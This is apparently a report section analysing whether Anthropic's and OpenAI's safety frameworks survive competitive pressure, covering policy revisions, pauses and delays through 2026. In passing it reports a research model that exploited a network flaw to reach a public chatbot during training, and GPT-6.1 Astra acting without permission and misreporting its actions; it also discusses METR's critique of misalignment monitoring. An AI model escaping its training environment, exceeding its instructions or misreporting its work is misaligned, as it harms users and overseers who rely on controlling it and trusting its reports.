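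## Do safety commitments hold when they cost market position?

For now, the main limits on releasing a frontier model are those that developers set for themselves, since no insurer and few laws can stop a release. Since 2023, the leading companies have published safety frameworks in which they promise to take certain precautions if their models become dangerous.

The race models predict that developers will weaken their safety commitments when rivals are close or when keeping the commitments becomes expensive. If there is a race to the top instead, good practices should spread from one developer to the others and last. Both could happen, with practices spreading while they are cheap and weakening once they become expensive.

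For the first few years, companies' safety promises were rarely tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that until then the company had considered its models safe to release because they were not capable enough to do severe harm. By 2026 that reasoning no longer applied to every model, and companies had to give up more to keep their promises.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

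Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models and committed Anthropic to pausing training and release if those safeguards were not ready. It described the safeguards for levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some of the higher-level safeguards to be more than any single company could achieve, and had hoped governments would be helping by the time models needed them.

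Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could also loosen them if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

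Anthropic did meet its first demanding requirement. In May 2025 it adopted the level 3 safeguards, including the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But it has also relaxed parts of the policy several times, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
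|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It doubled the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six | Short deadlines led to frequent tests instead of thorough ones |
| March 2025 | It stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thefts that level 3 security must prevent | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users |
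| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause | Its competitors might not pause too |
| July 2026 | It began sending the full text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance | Some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely |

Most of these reasons are plausible, and other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the company still writes the rules that bind it. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It resolved the delay by extending the deadline. A three-day delay is trivial, but a developer could excuse a serious breach in the same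 way.

#### The February 2026 revision

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept its existing safeguards. But it turned some stricter ones, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents this as a response to a collective-action problem. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company gave three further reasons in its announcement:

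- Tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and by the time researchers finished a longer laboratory study, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety.
- No company could meet the highest security standard alone. The research organisation RAND calls that standard "currently not possible".

Competition is the main reason the developer did not keep its promise. Without rivals, it could have paused until the safeguards existed, however hard they were to build.

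Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, which it originally defined as those that could fit two years of AI progress into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
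| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one close competitor is careless | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

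The second commitment resembles the cooperative strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as its rival does. The last row describes the kind of race that worries pessimists most, and Anthropic has promised the least for that case. Such a race also becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each of four competitors independently has a 70% chance of being able to prove that it is careful, the chance that all four can do so is only 24%.

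The timing only partly fits the race models. Anthropic was gaining customers quickly in February 2026 and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It weakened its promise because it expected that keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage later.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They welcome the new risk reports, which explain why the company thinks it should proceed and can cover models it uses only internally.

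Williams and Freund also recognize that Anthropic gave up a credible way to warn others. A pause could have pushed them to act, but the company can now publish a report that calls a risk unacceptable and release the model anyway. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. This is a strong criticism, because the collective-action argument does not explain why Anthropic left out commitments that would hardly have slowed it down.

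### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI promised not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability could open a new route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve.

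OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

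The rule on Critical models first mattered in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements but let other work on the model continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

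Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The company did not halt all development of Astra in August, but by then it had said only that the model might be Critical, and it was already introducing stricter safeguards. By the time it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, it could argue that the condition for a halt no longer applied. A developer that decides when a model has crossed a threshold also largely controls when its promise takes effect.

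OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the company denies this. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking.

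### Delays that had a price

OpenAI has accepted some delays and expense for safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, an important stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research and puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

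Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that the safeguards described in its 186-page report made one unnecessary. Anthropic was usually the more cautious of the two, so their reputations would not have predicted this. OpenAI probably paused more because its models had caused the more serious accident than because of its written policy. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, offered another explanation, telling Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

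A second pause followed another accident. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to train offline exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, so it appears to have missed its own standard. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

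Customers do not see a model in training, so a company that cared only about its next sale would have had little reason for either pause. Fear of lawsuits, new regulation and resignations could explain both, as could a belief that the models were dangerous. OpenAI has published nothing that distinguishes between these motives.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. But it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

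OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercially awkward time. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Suppose GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's annual revenue of about $50 billion by 5%. A one-month delay would then have cost about $200 million, or 0.4% of a year's revenue. A developer that can afford a one-month delay might still refuse a six-month one.

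Concern for customers is probably the best explanation for the delay. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions endangers the business using it, so the decision fits the view that safety is profitable. Liability was another reason to delay. Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have helped anyone who later sued. No law required the delay. The company may also have acted out of conviction, but that is hard to detect when it had selfish reasons to delay as well.

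#### Models for selected users

A developer gives up less by restricting a model than by withholding it. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved only the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Because this restriction mainly protects outsiders, fear of being blamed for a cyberattack explains it, rather than customers' demand for reliability, especially since OpenAI could still earn most of the revenue.

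Anthropic gave up more when it kept Mythos Preview from general release, but it believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time. Its decision fits both the first situation in its revised policy, in which it promises to delay while it has a clear lead, and the race models, in which a leader can wait without losing its place.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the people closest to these decisions think the commitments are far too weak. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. Kim quotes him in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* as writing on 8 September that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave up money to leave, which makes his warning more credible than one from someone who profits by giving it, though he could still be wrong about the danger. Anthropic's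 leadership did not dismiss the concern, and Amodei published his proposal to pace the frontier four days after Coxon's warning.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. Its pauses in August and September support the claim about slowing down, but both followed accidents.

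On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, as it had said six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

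If the companies keep these models off the market, they give up a lot of revenue for safety. But they can still use the models internally, including to develop better ones, and a model can cause an accident before it goes on sale, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

On 20 October, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than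 the public evidence suggested.

A low risk of catastrophe may not stay low as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that its safeguards would fail if it tried. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises to 2.5%, 50 times as high. The developer would have to greatly improve its safeguards or alignment training to keep the risk at 0.05%.

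METR's review also shows some value in the policy Anthropic adopted in February. The company now publishes regular risk reports and has committed to seeking outside reviews of them. METR could criticise Anthropic's monitoring partly because it knew about evidence the public had not seen.

### How safety practices spread

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted a safety framework since Anthropic did. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which risks to track. According to Anthropic, some companies have also introduced classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. These classifiers are the best evidence for a race to the top, because they cost more than a published policy and protect people who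 are not customers.

But exceptions may spread too. OpenAI added its clause about careless competitors six months after Anthropic widened its own. The timing may be a coincidence, since both companies faced the same rivals. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing risk reports in return.

Little evidence suggests that customers drove any of this copying. Employees had more direct influence, by designing the safeguards and threatening to leave. Public pressure mattered most after accidents, when OpenAI took new steps such as monitoring all tool-using training runs of its most capable models. This pressure depends on outsiders learning about an accident, and it may fade before the next one.

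The law can require companies to adopt a safety practice that a competitor began by choice, even if they would never have copied it voluntarily. Anthropic says that the early frameworks helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union, which now require frontier developers to publish frameworks of their own. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices matched the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

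But so far, these laws leave developers largely free to choose what they promise. California's governor signed SB 53 five months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law did not prevent the change.
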